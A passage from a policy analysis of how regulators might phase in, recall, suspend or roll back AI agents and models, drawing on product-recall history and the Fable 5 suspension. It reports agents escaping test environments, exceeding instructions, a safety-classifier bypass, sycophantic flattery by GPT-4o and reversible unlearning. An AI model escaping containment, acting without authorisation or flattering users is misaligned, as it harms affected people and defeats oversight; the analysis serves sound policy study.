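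A vendor that revises its prompts every two weeks could have a very different agent after a year, even if no single revision looks significant. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodically checking whether a series of updates adds up to a significant change, though it warns about the added burden.

A system's behaviour can change even when nobody has modified it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's software for scoring surgical risk gets a routine update. A second company's ward monitor uses those scores to set its alarms, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. An agent that keeps notes between runs can also drift on its own. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace their drift. Perversely, an exempt agent's behaviour can drift a long way without affecting its exemption, because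 its design stays the same.

If regulators set the threshold low, most hosted agents would lose their exemption within months, probably sooner than under any deadline. But vendors might then hold back repairs to avoid triggering the full set of duties. CERRE also sees this danger. One solution would be to let vendors close security holes or add approval steps without losing the exemption, but end it for changes such as a new tool or a wider permission. EU product law already tends toward this approach. The Commission's general guide to product rules treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Under its draft guidance on cybersecurity, an update is assessed by whether it brings new or greater risks.

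No threshold applies to an agent that nobody changes, so a hiring agent built on downloaded weights and left unmodified on the manufacturer's own server would stay exempt indefinitely. It would also miss the security fixes that a hosted agent receives. If the manufacturer makes a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's duties. According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require the manufacturer to tell the original vendor.

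### Medical devices

Exemptions for existing products can last a long time, as they did for American medical devices. Before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, most devices reached patients without federal review. The law required makers of high-risk devices to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they were safe and effective, but types already on sale could stay on the market until the agency called for that evidence. Makers could also sell new devices after a much lighter review if they showed that the devices were "substantially equivalent" to old ones.

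The FDA was slow to require full evidence for the old device types. In 1990 Congress pressed it to finish, but in 2009 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that high-risk types, including all-metal artificial hips, were still going through the lighter review. The FDA did not require full evidence for the hips until 2016, forty years after the amendments and more than five years after the manufacturer DePuy recalled a model that was failing unusually often.

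The exemption therefore covered products that did not exist in 1976. The EU's rule is narrower because a later copy must have the same design as the exempt one, whereas the American rule also covered new designs if they were comparable to exempt ones. But if regulators treat a new model or set of tools as a minor change, the two rules would work in much the same way.

Congress took a similar approach to cybersecurity in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023. Companies that apply to sell a device with software that can connect to the internet must now plan how they will find and fix security flaws, supply patches, and list the device's software components. Because these duties are tied to the application, they do not cover an infusion pump that a hospital bought in 2019. If the maker later changes the design enough to need a new FDA review,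 the duties apply to the new version but not to pumps already in use. Hospitals often keep such equipment for ten years or more.

### Positive train control

In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law within five weeks. It gave American railroads until the end of 2015 to retrofit positive train control on main lines carrying passengers or the most toxic chemicals. The system stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast.

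Railroads run trains on one another's tracks, so each railroad's equipment had to work with every other's. Some of that equipment did not exist in 2008, and the railroads also had to obtain radio spectrum. They had fair grounds to complain about the cost, which the Federal Railroad Administration had estimated would exceed the measurable safety benefits by about twenty to one. By autumn 2015, few railroads were ready. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals in January rather than break the law. In October, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions.

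Most railroads needed the extra time. In December 2020, the Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track that required it. The industry had spent well over $10 billion. In May 2015, while railroads were still installing the system, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at about twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the derailment.

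### What makes a deadline hold

The railroads missed their deadline because the equipment was unfinished, and complied five years late, once it worked. The EU's high-risk deadline slipped for a similar reason. Providers were to rely on technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their delivery dates in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in preparation. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only once standards and guidance were available. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but may have to move again if the standards are late.

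Someone also has to pay for the retrofit. Congress made the railroads pay for train control. Large freight companies could raise the money, while commuter lines depended heavily on public funds. The vendor of a hosted hiring agent can spread the cost of an approval step over all its customers, but a company that built its own agent on downloaded weights would pay the full cost itself.

The penalty has to be one that regulators are willing to use. In 2015, enforcing the law on train control would have meant stopping commuter trains, and the railroads knew that Congress would not allow it. The deadline extension required them to set yearly targets, and the regulator could fine those that fell behind without stopping any trains. The EU's rule on marking AI-generated output also relies on fines. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of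 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A deadline for requiring human approval of large payments could meet all three conditions for hosted agents: the software exists, the vendor can install it for every customer at once, and a regulator can fine the vendor while the agents keep running. For agents on downloaded weights, the regulator would first have to find the companies that run them.

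## Recalling an AI agent or model

If an agent is too dangerous to leave running until a deadline, a regulator may try to recall it. The EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it for the organisations using it. The European Commission's 2021 draft mentioned only the return, which suits physical products better than software on a remote server. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

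A withdrawal ends sales of an agent but leaves it running for existing customers, so a manufacturer that already uses a purchasing agent can keep ordering cartons with it. A recall also shuts the agent off for existing customers. A suspension cuts off access temporarily, with return expected once conditions are met. Italy's data protection authority caused one in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority then published its conditions, including a privacy notice and an age check, and the service returned about four weeks after the order.

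A provider can use the same switch to recall a hosted agent or to suspend it, but customers will respond differently. A company that expects its agent back in two weeks will pay for overtime, while one that does not will buy another agent. If a model's weights are available for download, the developer can withdraw the model by deleting the download page, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

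### The European Commission's power over models

Article 93 of the Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind most agents. It lets the Commission request that a developer meet its duties, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. A developer recalling a hosted model would presumably cut off access to it in the EU, both in its own products and in vendors' products. Cornelißen points out that the recall power is directed at developers and creates no new duties for companies that build on their models. A manufacturer running downloaded weights could therefore probably keep its copy after a recall.

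On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Regnier added the limit to extreme cases himself; Article 93 requires only that a measure be necessary and appropriate, and applies the same test to a recall as to a restriction. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

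A recall would normally come at the end of a long process. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and uses its formal powers if those are not enough. Before using Article 93, the Commission can also open a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Any order must state its exact grounds. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can skip this step in an emergency.

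The Commission may also lack the staff to judge a difficult case quickly. It presented a new team of 38 people shortly before its powers took effect in August, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not yet the resources, expertise and political backing.

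### Models still in testing

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Commission can act on such incidents, because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describing the Act as product legislation. Its central concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service, neither of which has happened to an unreleased model.

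The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Officials also argue that the exemption no longer protects a developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, a definition an escape hardly fits. The Commission's case may be stronger for models already on sale. Faisal lists two released models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, among those involved in Anthropic's incidents.

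Even if the Commission wins this argument, a recall would achieve little against an unreleased model, because no customer has it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees a similar problem with restricting a model's sale, because a company can reply that it has shut down that model and now uses another. He suggests that regulators spell out the precautions they may require, such as limits on internet access until a safety problem is solved.

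The first cases may settle some of this. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only asked for information and was assessing the answers. Stanciuc mentions fines as the possible penalty but does not mention a recall.

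### Who could order a recall in the United States

Congress has given no agency a general power to recall AI products. Several agencies have narrower powers that could reach some agents.

| Body | Law | What it can recall or stop | Would this reach the purchasing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | Vehicles and vehicle equipment with a safety defect | No, only an agent built into a vehicle |
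| Food and Drug Administration | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 518(e) | Medical devices, including software, that are likely to cause serious injury or death | No |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15 | Consumer products that pose a substantial hazard | No, and it is doubtful whether software sold without hardware counts |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Possibly, if the vendor misled its customers |
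| Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act | Exports, including foreign nationals' access to controlled technology inside the United States | Yes, if it runs on a hosted American model |
| Commerce Department | Rules on foreign technology under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Transactions involving technology from countries such as China | Partly, if it runs on a Chinese model |

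The FTC has no recall power, but its orders can have a similar effect. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC accused it of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in September 2026 and could force executives to testify, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026).

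The rules on foreign technology work more like a withdrawal. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, a few weeks later, from updating it. Americans who already had the program could keep using it at their own risk, with increasingly outdated protection. A similar order against a Chinese open-weight model would leave existing copies working.

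The agencies that oversee cars, medical devices and consumer goods must give a manufacturer a chance to answer before they order a recall. They seldom order one, because most manufacturers recall a product themselves once an order looks likely. Export controls are faster because Congress exempted them from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review. The exemption suits urgent cases, such as a weapons shipment about to leave port. In June 2026, the government used export controls for its order against Anthropic's two models.

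### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

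The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the ban on foreign nationals applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not demand a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

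The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, officials feared that others would soon do the same and gain abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous. The fear had some logic, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards.

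Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, that it exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that no tester had found a way to defeat the safeguards broadly. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. The order gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

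Later tests supported the first objection, although Anthropic ran them itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. CyberScoop likewise described the abilities in Amazon's report as nothing new. These results concern the bypass Amazon found and cannot rule out a worse, undiscovered one.

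On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic added another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong.

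The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to reject many requests that were probably safe. When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a company's coding agent runs on Fable 5, a weaker model may therefore do part of the job.

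Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the episode an unprecedented recall and apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. Anthropic also used the word "recalling". The shutdown affected customers as a recall would for those nineteen days, but "suspension" is the better term because Anthropic was working to restore access from the first evening. It did not yet know what the government would require, whereas OpenAI had a published list of conditions to meet in Italy.

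Critics who disagreed about AI regulation in general still objected to how the takedown was handled. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who both favour light regulation, argued in a commentary excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) that unexplained orders would make companies delay new models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He had thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but companies could at least predict them.

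Anthropic has since proposed making such decisions more predictable with a scale for rating bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A government could set a score on such a scale as the threshold for suspension, though it would want someone other than the model's developer to do the scoring.

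The case is good evidence that a developer can shut off a hosted model for every customer within hours. But the model was only three days old, so the case is of little use for judging how entrenchment affects a recall. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but hardly any could have reorganised their work around it in three days, and most could return to the model they had been using the previous Monday.

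Companies with automatic updates may have had more trouble. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that some products switch to the newest model automatically. It advises companies to look for the suspended models under other names, in fallback settings and inside vendors' tools, and to check whether foreign employees could reach them indirectly. If the purchasing agent's vendor had chosen automatic updates, the manufacturer could have lost its agent that Friday evening even if it had never heard of Fable 5.

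### How well product recalls work

Recalling a physical product depends on finding its owners and persuading them to act. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office reported that American owners had brought in about 65% of recalled vehicles for repair, on average. The rate falls as cars get older. The research company J.D. Power calculated in 2017 that it was 73% for vehicles from model years 2013 to 2017 and 44% for model years 2003 to 2007. Older cars have often been sold several times, so the manufacturer's letter may go to a previous owner.

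Takata's airbags show how dangerous and hard to fix a defect can be once a product is in wide use. The chemical that inflated them broke down over years of heat and humidity, and could then explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. More than 67 million of the airbags were recalled in the United States, the largest vehicle recall in the country's history, and the explosions have killed at least 28 people there. Replacement parts ran short, so NHTSA gave priority to older cars in hot, humid states. As a stopgap, some owners received a new Takata airbag with the same basic weakness and had to return later for another replacement.

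Certain Honda and Acura cars from 2001 to 2003 had the most dangerous airbags. Tests in 2016 found that these airbags had as much as a 50% chance of exploding when they inflated. Honda had recalled the cars between 2008 and 2011 and repaired more than 70% of them, but about 313,000 were still unrepaired. NHTSA told their owners to stop driving them.

Manufacturers can update connected products remotely, without waiting for the owner to act. Samsung did this with the Galaxy Note 7, a phone it recalled in September 2016 because its batteries were catching fire. The replacement phones had batteries from another supplier, and some of those phones caught fire as well. In October Samsung discontinued the phone and recalled every one, about 1.9 million in the United States. By December, owners had returned about 93% of the American phones, and Samsung sent out an update that stopped the rest from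 charging.

The return rate was unusually high for a consumer product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in 2017 that buyers return or repair only about 6% of the recalled products in their hands. Samsung offered refunds, its phone networks knew who most of the owners were, and airlines refused to carry the phone. The network operator Verizon still refused at first to distribute the update, because it would disable customers' phones during the holidays, when some might have no other way to call for help. Verizon waited until January to distribute it.

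Samsung's investigators found in January 2017 that the Galaxy Note 7 batteries from its two suppliers had different faults. The company had replaced the phones before it understood why they burned. An AI vendor could make the same mistake by moving customers to another model when the fault was in the agent's permissions.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there, because NHTSA had found that its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The cars downloaded an update with more prominent warnings and extra checks. Autopilot stayed in use and no owner had to visit a garage, so the update would not have been a recall under the AI Act's definition, although it was one under American law.

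Nearly every car received the update, but it may not have solved the problem. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. The agency observed that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

A completion rate therefore needs adjusting before it can serve as the share of harm prevented, which is *a* in the earlier rule for deciding when withdrawal pays. Divide the products into groups. If group *i* causes a share *w*<sub>*i*</sub> of the harm and has a completion rate *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the remedy removes a share *e* of the harm wherever it is installed, then:

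*a* = *e* × (*w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)

In a hypothetical recall, newer cars make up 60% of the vehicles but cause 25% of the harm, while older cars make up 40% and cause 75%. At J.D. Power's completion rates of 73% for newer cars and 44% for older ones, owners repair 61% of the cars, which prevents 51% of the harm if the repair works perfectly. A remote update with a 100% completion rate does worse if it removes only 30% of the harm.

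Shutting off a hosted agent achieves a high completion rate because every copy stops. The agent can then do no further harm, though whatever customers use instead may. For agents running on downloaded weights, the completion rate would probably be no higher than for recalls of old cars, because the developer lacks even out-of-date addresses for the users.

### Marcus's case for recalling agents

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called for a much broader recall in October 2026. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, argues roughly as follows:

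1. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly caused serious incidents.
2. Since the problem is not confined to one company, nobody can trust the current generation of agents.
3. The companies' safety arrangements are too weak for the harm that could result.
4. A manufacturer should take a dangerously defective product off the market until it can fix it, as it would a car with defective brakes.
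5. Asking companies to disclose more, as the Trump administration had done, does not make the product safe.
6. The government should therefore impose a temporary recall now, before something worse happens.

Marcus bases his claim that safety arrangements are weak on an interview with David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI. Robinson said that the industry still worked too much like a start-up for systems whose failure could do more damage than a nuclear meltdown. He described himself as a writer rather than a scientist, but he had seen how the safety work was done. An article from the Carnegie Council also makes the comparison with cars. It calls for a product recall of language models and argues that this would be simpler and cheaper than Toyota's recall of 8.1 million cars. That is probably true of the recall itself, but the argument leaves out what customers lose when they can no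 longer use the product.

Marcus has good evidence that AI agent incidents are frequent. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (September 2026), he cited an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Most were not known to have done harm outside the companies. It is harder to say whether these incidents amount to a defect.

When a car's brakes are defective, engineers can usually identify the faulty part and the cars that contain it. Nobody can do this for an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions. But in *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a vehicle defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying the cause. Marcus could make the same argument about agents.

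He would then need to know how often they fail in normal use. Incidents have been counted without a matching count of tasks performed, so they don't give a failure rate, and the best-documented escapes happened in tests. Faisal reports that Anthropic found three in 141,006 runs, or about two in every 100,000. But in those cybersecurity tests the models had been assigned to break into systems, and a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. An agent ordering cartons might fail far less often, or in ways that such tests would never reveal.

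The class of products is also very wide. NHTSA recalls particular models from particular years, but "open-ended agents with internet access" would cover most agents on the market, including the purchasing agent, which emails suppliers and orders from their websites. Marcus would reply that they all share the fault. He argues in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that the danger comes from giving internet access to models that nobody can control, however capable they are. If he is right, a recall limited to certain developers or versions would leave the same fault in other agents.

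His argument is weaker on the remedy. Owners of recalled cars know they will get them back because a mechanic can replace a brake in an afternoon. Marcus wants agents off the market "until they can be fixed", but he also believes that nobody knows how to control the underlying models, so the recall could last for years. Speaking to PBS, he proposed more modest measures: standards that develop over time, monitoring of agents, and better sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep a system off the internet. If those measures would be enough to let agents return, a regulator could require them while the agents stay in use. Otherwise, Marcus is proposing an indefinite ban and needs to defend it as one.

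Anthropic could return Fable 5 to service after nineteen days because it had a specific bypass to block. If a model were recalled for general unreliability, there would be no single fault to fix, and the government would have to decide what evidence of improvement to accept. It could, for example, set a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in independent tests. Without a published limit, every developer would be in the same position as Anthropic on 12 June.

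A recall also wouldn't reach all the dangerous copies, since attackers and some businesses could keep using models they had downloaded. The developers would still have their own models, and a recall from customers wouldn't prevent escapes during internal testing.

Marcus could answer that partial protection is better than none, and that waiting for proof is unwise when the harm could be catastrophic. This is a serious argument for hosted agents, because a developer can switch one off the same evening and switch it back on if the alarm proves false, whereas brake recalls take years to reach most cars. While companies can still manage without their agents, a shutdown does little harm and can be reversed, so it should require less evidence than a permanent ban.

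The evidence so far supports a narrower measure than the one Marcus wants. When a developer's agents keep acting without authorisation and the developer cannot explain why, a regulator could suspend the agents' open internet access, giving written reasons and a stated test for restoring it. The purchasing agent could still reach the bank and the suppliers on an approved list, but not the rest of the web. The manufacturer would have to find new suppliers by hand for a while, but it would still receive its cartons.

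## Rolling back versions and removing capabilities

Cutting off an agent's open internet access is a form of rollback, a word that people use for at least four different operations.

| Operation | Who can do it | How fast | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | The developer, for a hosted model; the vendor, for its program and prompts; the manufacturer, for its own downloaded copy | Hours to a day or so, if someone has kept the old version | Past orders, the agent's notes, credentials it has shared, and perhaps a combination of parts that nobody has tested |
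| Removing knowledge or skill from the model | The developer; anyone with the weights, for their own copy | Days to months | Traces that further training can revive, and every older copy |
| Undoing the agent's actions | Whoever controls the affected record, such as a supplier or bank | Seconds for a draft, weeks for a disputed payment, never for some actions | Whatever outsiders have already read or done |
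| Taking away tools or permissions | The vendor, the manufacturer, or the service that issued the credential | Minutes to hours | Past actions, the underlying fault, and work that a person must now do |

The manufacturer might need several of these at once. Suppose the vendor moved its purchasing agent to a new model on 1 November, and a month later an accountant noticed that the agent had been accepting inflated quotes.

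### Restoring an earlier version

The vendor could bring back October's model within hours if the model's developer still offers it. The orders the agent placed in November would still stand, and any password it had given a supplier would still work. The restored model would also read the notes its replacement had written, perhaps including one that records an inflated carton price as normal.

October's model might not behave as it did in October, either, because the vendor has since rewritten the prompts to suit the new model and added a tool for splitting orders. Nobody has tried the old model with these changes. If a vendor has released five versions each of the model, the prompts and the tools, changing one at a time, customers have used 13 of the 125 possible combinations. Restoring the model alone may well produce one of the other 112.

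Restoring all the parts together avoids this problem. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a recovery procedure, tested in advance by operators, that covers the prompt, configuration, memory, and versions of tools and outside connections. But restoring an old memory can be dangerous too. If a supplier changed its bank account in November, an agent restored to its October memory would send payments to the old account. It might also repeat orders placed since then because it had no record of them. In tests reported in *ACRFence* (2026), a coding agent restored to an earlier checkpoint repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without a restore.

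Reversing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was a simpler task for OpenAI because people used the model mainly for conversation. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April, watched early usage and users' comments over the weekend, and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

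That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, according to a Tuesday post by Sam Altman quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

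The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI initially believed that the changes together had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Its automated tests and a small trial with users had gone well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

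OpenAI later said it would add such a test and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the other figures looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI found the fault within three days partly because anyone could see it by reading the replies. Nobody reads most of what a purchasing agent writes, so it could overpay slightly on each order for months. The rollback also couldn't undo anything users had done that weekend on the model's advice.

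### Unlearning and disgorgement

If the problem is something a model knows or can do, the developer may try to remove only that. Machine unlearning means adjusting a trained model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Model disgorgement is a broader term for removing wrongly used data and its effects on a model, which can mean discarding the model.

American regulators have gone as far as requiring companies to delete models. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, of misleading users about face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Rite Aid's 2023 settlement required it to delete the images from its surveillance system and any algorithms built on them, and to tell other companies that held the images or algorithms to delete them too.

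Few other products depended on these specialised models. An order to delete a general-purpose model would amount to a recall, because it would stop every agent that runs on it.

A regulator could instead let the developer retrain the model without the offending data. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI model disgorgement* that retraining is the surest way to remove the data's influence but costs too much to repeat for every complaint. Even retraining on the same data can produce a model different enough to disrupt software that relies on it. Unlearning is cheaper but gives only a statistical assurance that the data's influence is gone. Developers can also train separate sub-models on separate portions of the data and delete one when necessary, but they must plan for this before training.

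### Whether removed abilities return

Researchers test unlearning by trying to reverse it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a strict version of the test, in which researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and then ask about the rest. If the model can recall those too, the unlearning had only hidden them. In a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger that the paper cites, recovery exceeded 88%.

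Training on unrelated data can also restore suppressed capabilities. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which retraining a model on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU, a well-known unlearning method, had suppressed.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much retraining it takes to undo different kinds of removal. They trained small models, with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. After RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text to catch up with a model that had learned biology normally. When the researchers instead left biology articles out of the original training data, catching up took 85 million tokens, or 92 million if they also left out related subjects. It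 also took 92 million with their own method, which confines biology to certain parameters during training and then deletes those parameters.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models about 27 times as large. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of such text. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier protections added after training. One of those protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it wore off quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

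These results are encouraging for future models, but filtering can't be retrofitted to a model already in use because it requires training a replacement. The attack also took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so the experiment can't show how well the filtered models would resist someone with a much larger budget.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports some progress in removing material from finished models. In its tests, models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and were then retrained on a tenth of the removed material. The new method left less for an attacker to extract than standard unlearning did, and its best version stayed close to a model never trained on the material. An attacker with more of the material could retrain the model for longer.

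*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several known methods with up to 510 steps of retraining. Some slowed the return of the knowledge, but only when each step changed the model by a small amount, and attackers can choose the size of their steps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that, in theory, even complete removal doesn't guarantee slow recovery. It gives examples in which a model retains no information about the removed data but can still recover the ability in one training step.

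Relearning is less of a worry for hosted models, because customers can't retrain them unless the developer offers that as a service. Even then, the developer may be able to remove the knowledge again, as *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) did.

An agent with a search tool can also look up information missing from its model. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no defence withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage.

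Unlearning would probably do little to fix the purchasing agent. These experiments dealt mostly with factual knowledge, and a tendency to accept inflated quotes isn't a set of facts that a developer can list for deletion.

### Old copies of open-weight models

When a developer releases a safer version of an open-weight model, it publishes new files. Copies that people have already downloaded do not change, and neither do the models they have built from those copies.

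An attacker who wants the removed ability can use the old version instead of retraining the new one to recover it. Removal protects against attackers only if the developer does it before the first release. A company that wants the safer version has to download it, repeat its own customisation and test the result. Many will put this off, as they do with ordinary software patches.

### Undoing what the agent has done

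The manufacturer would also like its money back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exactly undoing an agent's action:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever is responsible for the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An unsent draft order can meet all three. The manufacturer can only ask to cancel once a supplier has received the order, and can only ask for a partial refund once the packing line has used the cartons.

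Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, agreed with only 75, and rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than first labeled, so the true share in that class could be higher.

Restoring the earlier state can itself do damage. In the same researchers' tests, restoring a saved file erased changes someone else had made since. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person would have to settle any that overlapped.

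When the earlier state can't be restored exactly, a compensating action such as a cancellation or refund may be the next best option. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs an agent's tool calls and, after a failure, looks for an action to offset each one. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. That could be badly wrong if the agent had emailed the manufacturer's maximum price to a supplier.

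*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had mechanisms for reversing external effects such as payments.

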